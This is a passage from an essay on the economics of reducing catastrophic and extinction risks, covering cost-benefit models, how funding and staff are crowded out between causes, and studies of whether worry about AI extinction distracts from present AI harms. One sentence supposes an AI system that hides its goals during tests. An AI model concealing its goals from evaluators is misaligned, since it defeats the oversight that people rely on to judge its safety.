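Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each if everyone in the world counts equally. If it reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost would fall to $16,000 per life, still about three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The package looks cheap to the Department of Transportation, which compares it with road safety, but not to a donor who could buy nets. However, the full $400 billion could not be spent on nets at the same cost per life. At $5,000 per life, it would have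 to save 80 million people, and malaria kills only about 600,000 a year.

The result also depends on who pays. Australia, with 27 million people, would gain only about $53 billion from the same reduction in risk, so it would not fund the package alone. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh calls human survival a global public good in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Shulman and Thornley point out that a $1 trillion measure could be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

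In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also counts only people now alive but gets a much larger figure. Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. With each life valued at $10 million, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is only 0.1%, optimal spending is zero.

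The 15.8% doesn't fit these assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American, but lowering each person's risk of death by 0.25 points is worth only

0.0025 × $10 million = $25,000.

The March 2025 version of the model appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

Jones also makes very different assumptions from Shulman and Thornley about what money can achieve. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $1 trillion would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, whereas Jones assumes the same reduction would take a year of American GDP, or about $29 trillion. This gap is much wider than the eightfold gap between superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction, and there is even less evidence for settling it.

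### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

All of these calculations treat each programme separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give wrong results when a catastrophe, or the cost of averting it, is large enough to make a whole society poorer. The paper measures the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the share it would actually have to give up.

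In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at the later date. Welfare at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so losses hurt more as people get poorer. If consumption starts at 1, total welfare is

- −1 − 1 ÷ 0.25 = −5 if people avert neither
- −1 ÷ 0.65 − 1 ÷ 0.325 = −4.62 if they avert one
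- −1 ÷ 0.4225 − 1 ÷ 0.4225 = −4.73 if they avert both

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, so averting each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But averting both is worse than averting just one, because paying to avert the first leaves people with less and makes the second payment more painful. The second catastrophe also makes averting the first more valuable. If people faced only one catastrophe, they would give up just 33%.

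The general rule uses a number η for how much more a loss hurts when people are poorer. It is 2 in this example, and Martin and Pindyck assume it is above 1. If w is the share of consumption people would give up to avert a catastrophe and τ is the share it costs, they define

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should then choose the group of catastrophes with the highest value of

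(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. With η = 2, the benefit B is 1 and the cost K is 0.5 for the first catastrophe, while B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of the others.

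| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| Second or third | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 = 1.28 |
| First and one other | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.344 = 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.563 = 1.41 |

A government that chose the best single project and then kept adding projects as long as each one helped would avert the first catastrophe and one other. It would do better to avert only the other two.

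A long list of small threats can cause the same problem. If averting each threat is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when η = 2 and only 6 when η = 4, however long the list is.

The correction is small for most of the measures that governments now consider. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.1% of American GDP a year. Suppose society has already averted a catastrophe, with a benefit worth 10% of consumption. With η = 2, the next project must be worth about 1.11 times its cost instead of just more than its cost. A programme that returns five dollars for every dollar spent still passes easily. The correction matters much more for sweeping restrictions on technology, or for spending on the scale that Jones recommends.

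Governments can usually only make a catastrophe less likely, so Martin and Pindyck extend the model to include partial reductions in risk. If each further reduction in a risk costs the same proportion of consumption, the best plan usually eliminates some threats, ignores others and partly reduces at most one. If the first steps against every threat cost almost nothing, as they might in a neglected field, each threat should get some effort.

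The model treats catastrophes as losses of consumption that people live through. Extinction risks can have the opposite effect, with one lowering the value of preventing another, as Thorstad's formula shows. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from an engineered germ is worth about a tenth less, because AI might kill the people who were saved.

### Risks that raise other risks

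Some problems are dangerous mainly because they make other disasters more likely. Ord calls these risk factors, and war between great powers is the clearest example. It could lead to the use of nuclear weapons and revive biological weapons, which Shulman and Thornley note were used in both world wars. Governments that fear losing to a rival may also deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. Even without a war, preparing for one could have some of these effects.

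Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of a great-power war this century and that such a war would double the total existential risk. If the overall risk is Ord's 1 in 6, it must be 12.5% without a war and 25% with one. Ensuring that no such war happened would lower the overall risk by about 4 percentage points, more than eliminating the engineered pandemic risk in Ord's table. A ministry that listed only the final causes of extinction would miss most of this benefit.

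It could also count the benefit twice, once under war and again under nuclear weapons, germs and AI. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by combining related threats. If the same policy would reduce both nuclear and biological terrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe with two possible forms.

A large risk factor may not be the best thing to fund, either. Governments already spend heavily on diplomacy and defence, and a foundation may have little influence over whether two great powers fight. A small project that keeps military officers talking during a crisis might still be very good value, because it would help with several threats.

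A measure against one risk can also increase another. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a country able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. This is a reason to build deflection systems only when they are needed, or under international control, though hardly anyone thinks it is a reason to stop looking for asteroids.

### Measures that help in both ordinary and extreme cases

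A funder can avoid some disputes about probability by choosing measures that would be worthwhile even if the worst case never happened. Shulman and Thornley make this argument for their pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

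They assume that such pandemics happen about once a century, in which case the measures would have to prevent one in five. If the interval is 39 to 59 years, as the Lancet group's estimate and the record of past epidemics suggest, preventing about one in ten would be enough. Whether the measures would achieve this is still a judgement, but researchers can test parts of it in ordinary outbreaks. Any protection against an engineered germ that could kill billions would then be an additional benefit.

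Cleaning indoor air with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can reduce the spread of influenza every winter, and filters also remove wildfire smoke. These measures could work against an unknown airborne germ from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone had identified it or started on a vaccine. They would do little against a disease that spreads through water or insects.

Whether disease surveillance helps in both cases depends on its design. Laboratories that test only for known viruses can track influenza but may miss a deliberately altered germ. Shulman and Thornley's package includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would instead look for any genetic material becoming more common in waterways and sewage. A system covering the United States would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A few sampling sites in large cities and airports might provide much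 of the warning for far less, so the first part of the system could do more good per dollar than the rest.

Food reserves are useful after a failed harvest or when war interrupts trade, but they would help less in the famine that simulations predict after a war between the United States and Russia. The world's grain stocks would last roughly four months at normal rates of use. They could still give countries time to share out animal feed and plant crops that tolerate cold. Storing enough for several years would cost far more and would rarely be useful in ordinary times.

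The overlap between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe is harder to judge for AI. Research that makes present systems more reliable helps their users, but the same methods might fail on a system that can hide its goals during tests. A funder who wants to protect against AI takeover therefore can't assume that every improvement in reliability helps.

Refuges, at the other extreme, could let a small group survive a global disaster and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges would do little for most people now alive, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives governments little reason to build them. They think governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations.

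## Opportunity cost in money and staff

Bed nets and research on AI takeover often do not compete for the same money, though a donor who compares them assumes that they do. How much a grant takes from another cause depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. How much a new hire takes from another cause depends on which job that person would have taken instead.

Every grant has an opportunity cost, but crowding out occurs only when resources for one problem fall because resources for another rise. Suppose a ministry spends $20 million of its fixed $100 million budget on a new threat. Its other programmes lose $20 million. If parliament adds $15 million to the budget because of the threat, they lose only $5 million. If a billionaire who would never have given to those programmes pays the whole $20 million, they lose nothing, though the money could still have done more good there.

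Health aid budgets grew during COVID-19. *Tracking development assistance for health and for COVID-19* (2021), a paper in *The Lancet*, found that donors provided $13.7 billion for the response in poorer countries in 2020. Of this, $12.3 billion was new money and $1.4 billion, or about 10%, was taken from existing health projects. The total loss to other aid may have been larger, since donors might otherwise have spent some of the new money on it.

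Staff are less interchangeable than money. An engineer who leaves a software company to work on AI safety does not reduce the number of people working on malaria, while an emergency planner who stops working on floods to plan for an epidemic leaves fewer people working on floods.

### Spending by cause

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven philanthropic funders of AI safety. Their grants add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the underlying figures are estimates, and the totals count some money twice because one funder gave it to another. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts private funding for nuclear risk at about $47 million a year.

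Biosecurity is hard to separate from ordinary public health. Aid for pandemic preparedness came to $374 million in 2019, according to the *Lancet* paper. Some funders of work on extinction risks give little to biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about 86% of its roughly $34 million to AI and 7%, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

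The other figures in the table come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the ClimateWorks Foundation and the research group Climate Policy Initiative.

| Cause | Amount | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $550 million (2025), $1.8 billion expected (2026) | Philanthropy only, not AI companies or governments | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| Pandemic preparedness | $374 million (2019) | Aid to poorer countries, not what countries spend on themselves | *The Lancet* |
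| Nuclear risk reduction | $47 million a year (as of 2022) | Philanthropy only | Toma |
| Climate, philanthropy | $9.3 to $15.8 billion (2023) | Gifts for reducing emissions | ClimateWorks |
| Climate, all finance | $1.9 trillion (2023) | Public and private investment | Climate Policy Initiative |
| Global health aid | $39.1 billion (2025) | Aid from governments, agencies and foundations | IHME |

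Moving all the AI safety money expected in 2026 to global health would raise health aid by about 5%. IHME found that this aid fell by $10.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the United States cut its contributions. That loss is nearly six times what the AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Moving the same money to climate work would raise climate philanthropy by 11 to 19%, but total climate finance by only 0.1%.

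A small percentage of health aid can still be a great many lives. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per life, $1.8 billion would save 360,000 people a year, though the cost would rise as charities used up the best opportunities. In GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the charity evaluator expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion this year. If returns are logarithmic from that level, the extra money would save about

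($1 billion ÷ $5,000) × ln(2.8) = 206,000 lives a year.

More than 4 million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, so the transfer might prevent the equivalent of about 5% of those deaths.

But much of the money would probably not move to health charities. Tallinn's fund supports humanity's long-term survival, and Schmidt Sciences, another funder on the list, supports academic research. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the most plausible source of a transfer because it already funds both AI safety and global health. The foundation accounts for about $1 billion of the expected $1.8 billion, and moving that amount would save about 140,000 lives a year on the same assumptions. This estimate is generous because it assumes that health charities could absorb the money within a year and that the last dollar GiveWell now grants saves lives as cheaply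 as its best charities do.

Someone who thinks AI safety grants achieve nothing should count those 140,000 lives as lost by funding them. But even if the money went to global health instead, global health would still be underfunded, mainly because of government decisions.

### Planning for a no-deal Brexit

Shortly before COVID-19, preparations for Brexit crowded out other emergency planning in the British civil service. From 2018, officials were preparing for the possibility that Britain would leave the European Union without an agreement, under the codename Operation Yellowhammer. By January 2019, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for emergency planning had paused all but "a small number of essential activities" to concentrate on Brexit, according to *Module 1*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, on pandemic preparedness (Hallett, 2024).

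The pause directly affected pandemic work. Reed counts, in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, almost 20 projects in the Department of Health that officials slowed, paused or stopped, including plans to prepare care homes for severe influenza. The board overseeing pandemic preparations did not meet for a year. In Northern Ireland, officials stopped updating their plans for a surge of patients and had not resumed when COVID-19 arrived.

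In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of an influenza pandemic. Of the 22 lessons it produced, 14 were still incomplete in June 2020. Yellowhammer was only part of the reason. The programme was already two years late, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline anyway.

Some of the Brexit work also proved useful. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could redeploy when the pandemic began. It had also learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. But the plans for expanding social care remained unfinished, and extra staff could not make up for years of missed preparation.

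In this case, the records show what work the planners would otherwise have done. Their unit was small, and the Cabinet Office had shifted staff between competing demands in at least 32 emergencies since 2009. A larger total budget would have helped much only if it had paid for more planners in advance.

In this case, an immediate problem took resources from preparation for a speculative threat, the opposite of the usual complaint. Because only Brexit had a deadline, officials put off pandemic work that seemed able to wait. The delay may have been reasonable in any one month, but over several years it left the country unprepared. Hallett acknowledges that politicians may be tempted to concentrate on the immediate problem instead of one that may never arrive.

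Hallett also found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", so moving the planners back would not have solved everything. Pandemic influenza was and still is the largest predictable risk from germs, and the inquiry finds it understandable that Britain gave it priority. But officials effectively prepared for no other disease, even though outbreaks of SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could be deadly. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered only influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

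The strategy also gave too little thought to prevention, and Britain had no system that it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. More staff working to the same strategy would mostly have produced a better influenza plan. The inquiry therefore recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case.

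### MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work

The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field after a last round of grants. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* reports that this round totaled over $30 million between 2020 and 2023. Politico (2021) reported that the money was then expected to go to the foundation's other interests, from climate change to education and public health. If so, work on nuclear war lost money to present and better-evidenced problems, and AI played no part in the shift.

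The size of the field's loss is less clear. Ord puts it at 45% of the field's money, but Toma, who had worked at a network of peace and security funders, gives a smaller share. MacArthur's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, about a third of $47 million.

Toma also expected Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to add about $10 million a year. That would leave a gap of only $5 million and make the next dollar about 1.1 times as valuable as before, instead of the 1.8 times implied by Ord's share. Toma made this forecast before MacArthur's last grants ended, so it may have been too hopeful, but Ord's account does not mention any replacement donors. Longview also funds work on existential risk from AI, so in this case donors worried about humanity's long-term future partly replaced the money that a general foundation had withdrawn.

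The loss of people could be worse than the loss of money, because another donor can replace a grant within a year, but an expert on arms control treaties takes much longer to train. MacArthur gave large, flexible, multi-year grants, some to organisations with few other major funders. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", and Ord reports that nuclear experts did have to look for other careers.

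MacArthur closed three other large programmes over the same few years. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said the nuclear field faced the worst problems because it had so few other funders. A donor thinking of leaving a field should therefore consider what share of its funding would disappear, as well as how much good the money could do elsewhere.

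### Global health and AI at Coefficient Giving

The best evidence that concern about catastrophes has drawn money away from present problems comes from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it committed $350 million to programmes that GiveWell recommended, but it committed only $300 million for the next three years combined, which returned its annual support to the 2020 level of $100 million. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who announced the cut in 2023, gave several reasons. The foundation's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had found more opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks and was reconsidering how to divide its money. It had also started new global health programmes, such as work on air pollution in South Asia, which competed with GiveWell's recommendations for funding.

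So part of the money cut went to work on catastrophic risks, but Berger and Oehlsen do not say how much. At most, it was the full $250 million a year, which would have saved 50,000 lives annually at $5,000 per life. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because some of the money no longer existed and some stayed in global health. Still, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) confirms that the foundation had revised its priorities to expand work on catastrophic risks.

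In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that the foundation's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. Grants for technical AI safety research grew from $46 million (about 7% of the total) to $157 million (about 15%). For AI safety as a whole, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about $400 million in public grants that year, around 40% of the total, compared with roughly 10% for GiveWell's recommendations. Nearly every fund then received a larger budget for 2026, though Berger says the foundation must still sometimes fund one cause at another's expense.

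Coefficient has since increased its funding for global health. It first promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026, then raised the commitment to $1 billion in July. That is about the same as the digest's estimate of Coefficient's AI safety spending this year, though GiveWell may not spend it all in 2026. Coefficient also halved the amount of good per dollar that it requires from global health grants. GiveWell lowered its own threshold from eight times its benchmark to six times, which it expects will allow about $90 million in extra grants this year.

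Some money probably moved from global health to catastrophic risks between 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 funding for both was growing. Global health now receives far more from Coefficient than it did before the increase in AI spending. The AI spending still has an opportunity cost, because Coefficient could have given that money to GiveWell too.

The growth may not last, because Coefficient Giving says that much of the future funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* notes that the gift may be a one-off, and takes these assets to be wealth from AI companies. If that is right, the AI boom is helping to pay for both mosquito nets and AI safety research, and a crash would force the foundation to choose between them again, as falling assets did in 2022 and 2023.

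When grant records are incomplete, growth in funding for one cause can look like money taken from another. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which tracks grants by funders associated with effective altruism, first reported that AI and other long-term priorities were crowding out funding for global health. Readers pointed out missing grants, and after adding them its author stopped endorsing some of the original conclusions. In the corrected data, GiveWell maintained its funding but did not grow as fast as the rest. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that, across organisations that encourage effective giving, about half the money still goes to global health and about 30% to global catastrophic risks.

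Spending on one catastrophic risk may be more likely to crowd out spending on another than spending on unrelated causes. A donor who already cares about extinction is more likely to be choosing between AI safety and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear winter, than between AI safety and a local hospital. In the discussion of the historical data, one reader noted that several organisations working on catastrophic risks other than AI, including ALLFED, had shrunk. The grants database did not show an overall fall in such work, but it covered only Open Philanthropy's grants.

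In March 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence, while leaving its older advice on other problems online. This shifted staff time away from those problems, because an adviser or writer who spends a day on AI can't spend it on global health. The effect on other fields depends on what the organisation's readers would have done without its advice, and nobody has good figures for that.

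Some evidence suggests that most people entering AI safety would probably have gone into technology otherwise. MATS, one of the largest training schemes, grew out of a summer programme intended to prepare software engineers for careers in the field. It started with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. More than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. The foundation also competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, GiveWell has more than doubled its research staff in two years, from 38 to 79, so any competition for researchers has not stopped it from growing.

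### Counter-terrorism after 2001

The AI safety grants expected in 2026 total far less than the United States has spent on preventing terrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that American governments were spending about $75 billion more per year on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, excluding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Terrorism killed about 1 in 3.5 million Americans per year from 1970 to 2007, including those who died in the 2001 attacks.

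Mueller and Stewart asked how many attacks would have to be on the way for the extra spending to be worthwhile. They assumed that it reduced the expected losses by 45 percentage points, on top of what earlier security measures already achieved. If a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would cause $100 million in losses, the break-even number is

$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year,

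or more than four a day. For attacks as costly as those of 2001, at about $200 billion each, the same calculation gives five every six years. Aaron Clauset, whose study of wars appears earlier, and Ryan Woodard (2013) estimated that the chance of at least one attack that deadly anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 was 11 to 35%. That works out at roughly 0.3 to 1% a year, far below the 83% that the spending would need.

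The break-even calculation includes attacks that would have happened without the extra security, and it is hard to believe there would have been four a day. This largely answers the objection that attacks may have been rare because the security measures worked.

The more serious objection concerns attacks worse than any on record. If terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in a large city and caused $5 trillion in losses, the extra spending would break even at a yearly chance of

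$75 billion ÷ (0.45 × $5 trillion) = 3.3%.

Mueller thinks nuclear terrorism is far less likely than that, but there is no record of such attacks to settle the question. A defender of the spending could therefore appeal to a speculative threat, much as people do for AI takeover. The 45% is the weak point of that defence, because airport screening and guards outside public buildings would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. The possibility of such an attack therefore mainly justifies spending on securing nuclear material and detecting smuggling.

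Even if most of the $75 billion was a poor investment, it might not have gone to anything better. Congress approved much of it because of the attacks, and might otherwise have cut taxes or borrowed less. But the sum is about 40 times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. A government could free as much money for present problems by cutting the least effective fortieth of this security spending as by persuading all of those funders to change causes.

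## Whether attention to one threat reduces attention to others

Some critics of work on the risk of extinction from AI object more to the attention it receives than to the money. According to the distraction claim, talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that prioritizing hypothetical harms would shift money and legislators' attention from existing ones.

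It is hard to test whether attention to one threat reduces attention to others, because "attention" can mean worry, reading time, news coverage or parliamentary time. People may be able to worry about any number of threats, but their reading time is limited. Front pages and parliamentary sitting days are limited too, though editors and party leaders choose which subjects to drop. A new threat could therefore halve the news coverage of an old one without making anybody less worried about it.

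### Limited worry or spreading worry

In 1991, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer described worry as a limited resource, an idea called the finite pool of worry. Elke Weber later used it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If they are right, someone who becomes more worried about a recession will worry less about the climate.

The early evidence was thin. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) notes that the share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, as the financial crisis spread. But politicians also changed what they said about the climate in those years, which could explain the fall. The first direct test, from 2004, had only 14 farmers. Researchers showed some of them a forecast of a very dry spring and the others a record of past seasons. Those who saw the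 forecast worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty.

According to the rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, worry about one threat increases worry about others. In a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a short report of a death gave higher estimates of how often people die from other causes, including unrelated ones. On this view, frightening news about AI should make people more worried about other threats.

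### Climate worry during COVID-19

Psychologists could compare the two hypotheses during the pandemic because it frightened much of the world within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021). The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

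The second survey took place after three months of lockdown, yet 55% of respondents said that climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and only 33% said the reverse. When the question was about the threat to the UK alone, the two answers were almost level.

Comparing surveys from before and after an event can't isolate the event's effect. Between the two surveys, Britain saw school strikes over the climate, news of huge wildfires in Australia and a new law committing the country to net-zero emissions. These might have raised concern about climate change by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between whether people had heard about the strikes, the fires and similar events and how much their views changed. They suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people since the financial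 crisis.

A larger Norwegian survey did find a slight fall in worry about climate change, mainly among people born before 1980. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before the virus reached Norway, to January 2021. Across everyone who answered in either year, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

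Among the 2,065 people they could check, Gregersen and colleagues did not find that those most afraid of COVID-19 infection had lost the most concern about the climate. That pattern would be expected if the pandemic had used up people's capacity for worry. People who worried more about infection also tended to worry slightly more about climate change, perhaps because some people worry more about everything. This was not a severe test, because Norway had relatively few deaths, most respondents were not very afraid of catching the virus, and the survey did not ask about lost jobs or closed schools.

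*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. The team asked people about both and counted tweets and news stories about climate change, terrorism, the economy and other threats. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The team found the same in a large American survey that followed people over time. Its earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports the same pattern for terrorism, which has little to do with a virus. The team therefore proposed that people have a finite pool of attention rather than a finite pool of worry.

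An experiment can separate the effect of one threat from the effects of other events happening at the same time. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange randomly assigned 402 British adults to read about either the dangers of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Reading about COVID-19 made people more anxious but did not change their willingness to act against climate change. A second experiment, on helping refugees, had the same result. But participants had already lived with the pandemic for over a year, so one more article may have added little to what they already felt.

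### Posts and news stories

Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. The median daily share of links that mentioned climate change or global warming fell by 80%, from 0.25% before late March 2020 to 0.05% from then until early August.

The absolute number of climate links also fell, so their smaller share can't be explained only by people posting more about other things. People seem to have tweeted less about climate too. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064% when the pandemic began, while about 1.5% of tweets contained "covid". If people had simply added the "covid" tweets to their usual ones, the climate share would have fallen only to 0.143%. Many tweets about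 the pandemic didn't use that word, but added pandemic tweets would have had to make up more than half of all tweets to explain the whole drop.

Attention to climate change also returned when disasters occurred. Climate links on Facebook rose again in the autumn of 2020, during record wildfires and drought, and then fell back. The rise was largest in the western states, where the fires were worst.

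News organisations made a similar shift. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a count of online front pages in 11 countries, in which at least a quarter of the articles between January and October 2020 covered COVID-19. Newspapers across 50 countries printed much less about climate change in the early months of the pandemic. Readers therefore had fewer climate stories to share, so editors' choices may explain part of the drop on Facebook.

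The best evidence for a limit on worry itself also comes from Twitter. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes how the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analyzed nearly 19 million tweets. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. The pattern held both day to day and year to year. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and accounts for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The link weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

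This is good evidence about what people posted, but weaker evidence about what they felt, because different people may have been posting. Suppose 100 people each tweet once about climate change, 60 of them fearfully, and then 30 of those 60 start tweeting about the virus instead. The fearful share of climate tweets falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), although nobody has become less afraid of climate change. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem.

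Spisak and colleagues object that people answering surveys may exaggerate their concern about the climate because it seems the right thing to say. But that would affect answers both before and during the pandemic, so it can't easily hide a large fall. The surveys are therefore the better guide to worry. They don't rule out a limit on worry in more extreme conditions, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts.

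### An experiment with headlines about AI

All of this concerns threats from different fields, while the distraction claim is about two kinds of harm from the same technology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim directly in three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

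In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

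Participants then rated both existential and immediate harms. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

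The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
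| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, so participants had clearly taken them in. 

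Six of the seven results for immediate harm were increases too. Only one of those increases was clearly more than chance, but it is evidence against the distraction claim.

The exception is the second experiment, in which the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third experiment did not find this fall, and its published figures imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points, so a small distraction effect on this measure remains possible.

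People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Someone who gives human extinction about the same score as biased decisions is probably not comparing numbers of deaths, so these ratings are weak evidence of how people would rank the harms if they had to choose.

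The experiments also measured opinions after a single exposure to five headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and the participants were members of the public, not editors, donors or legislators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

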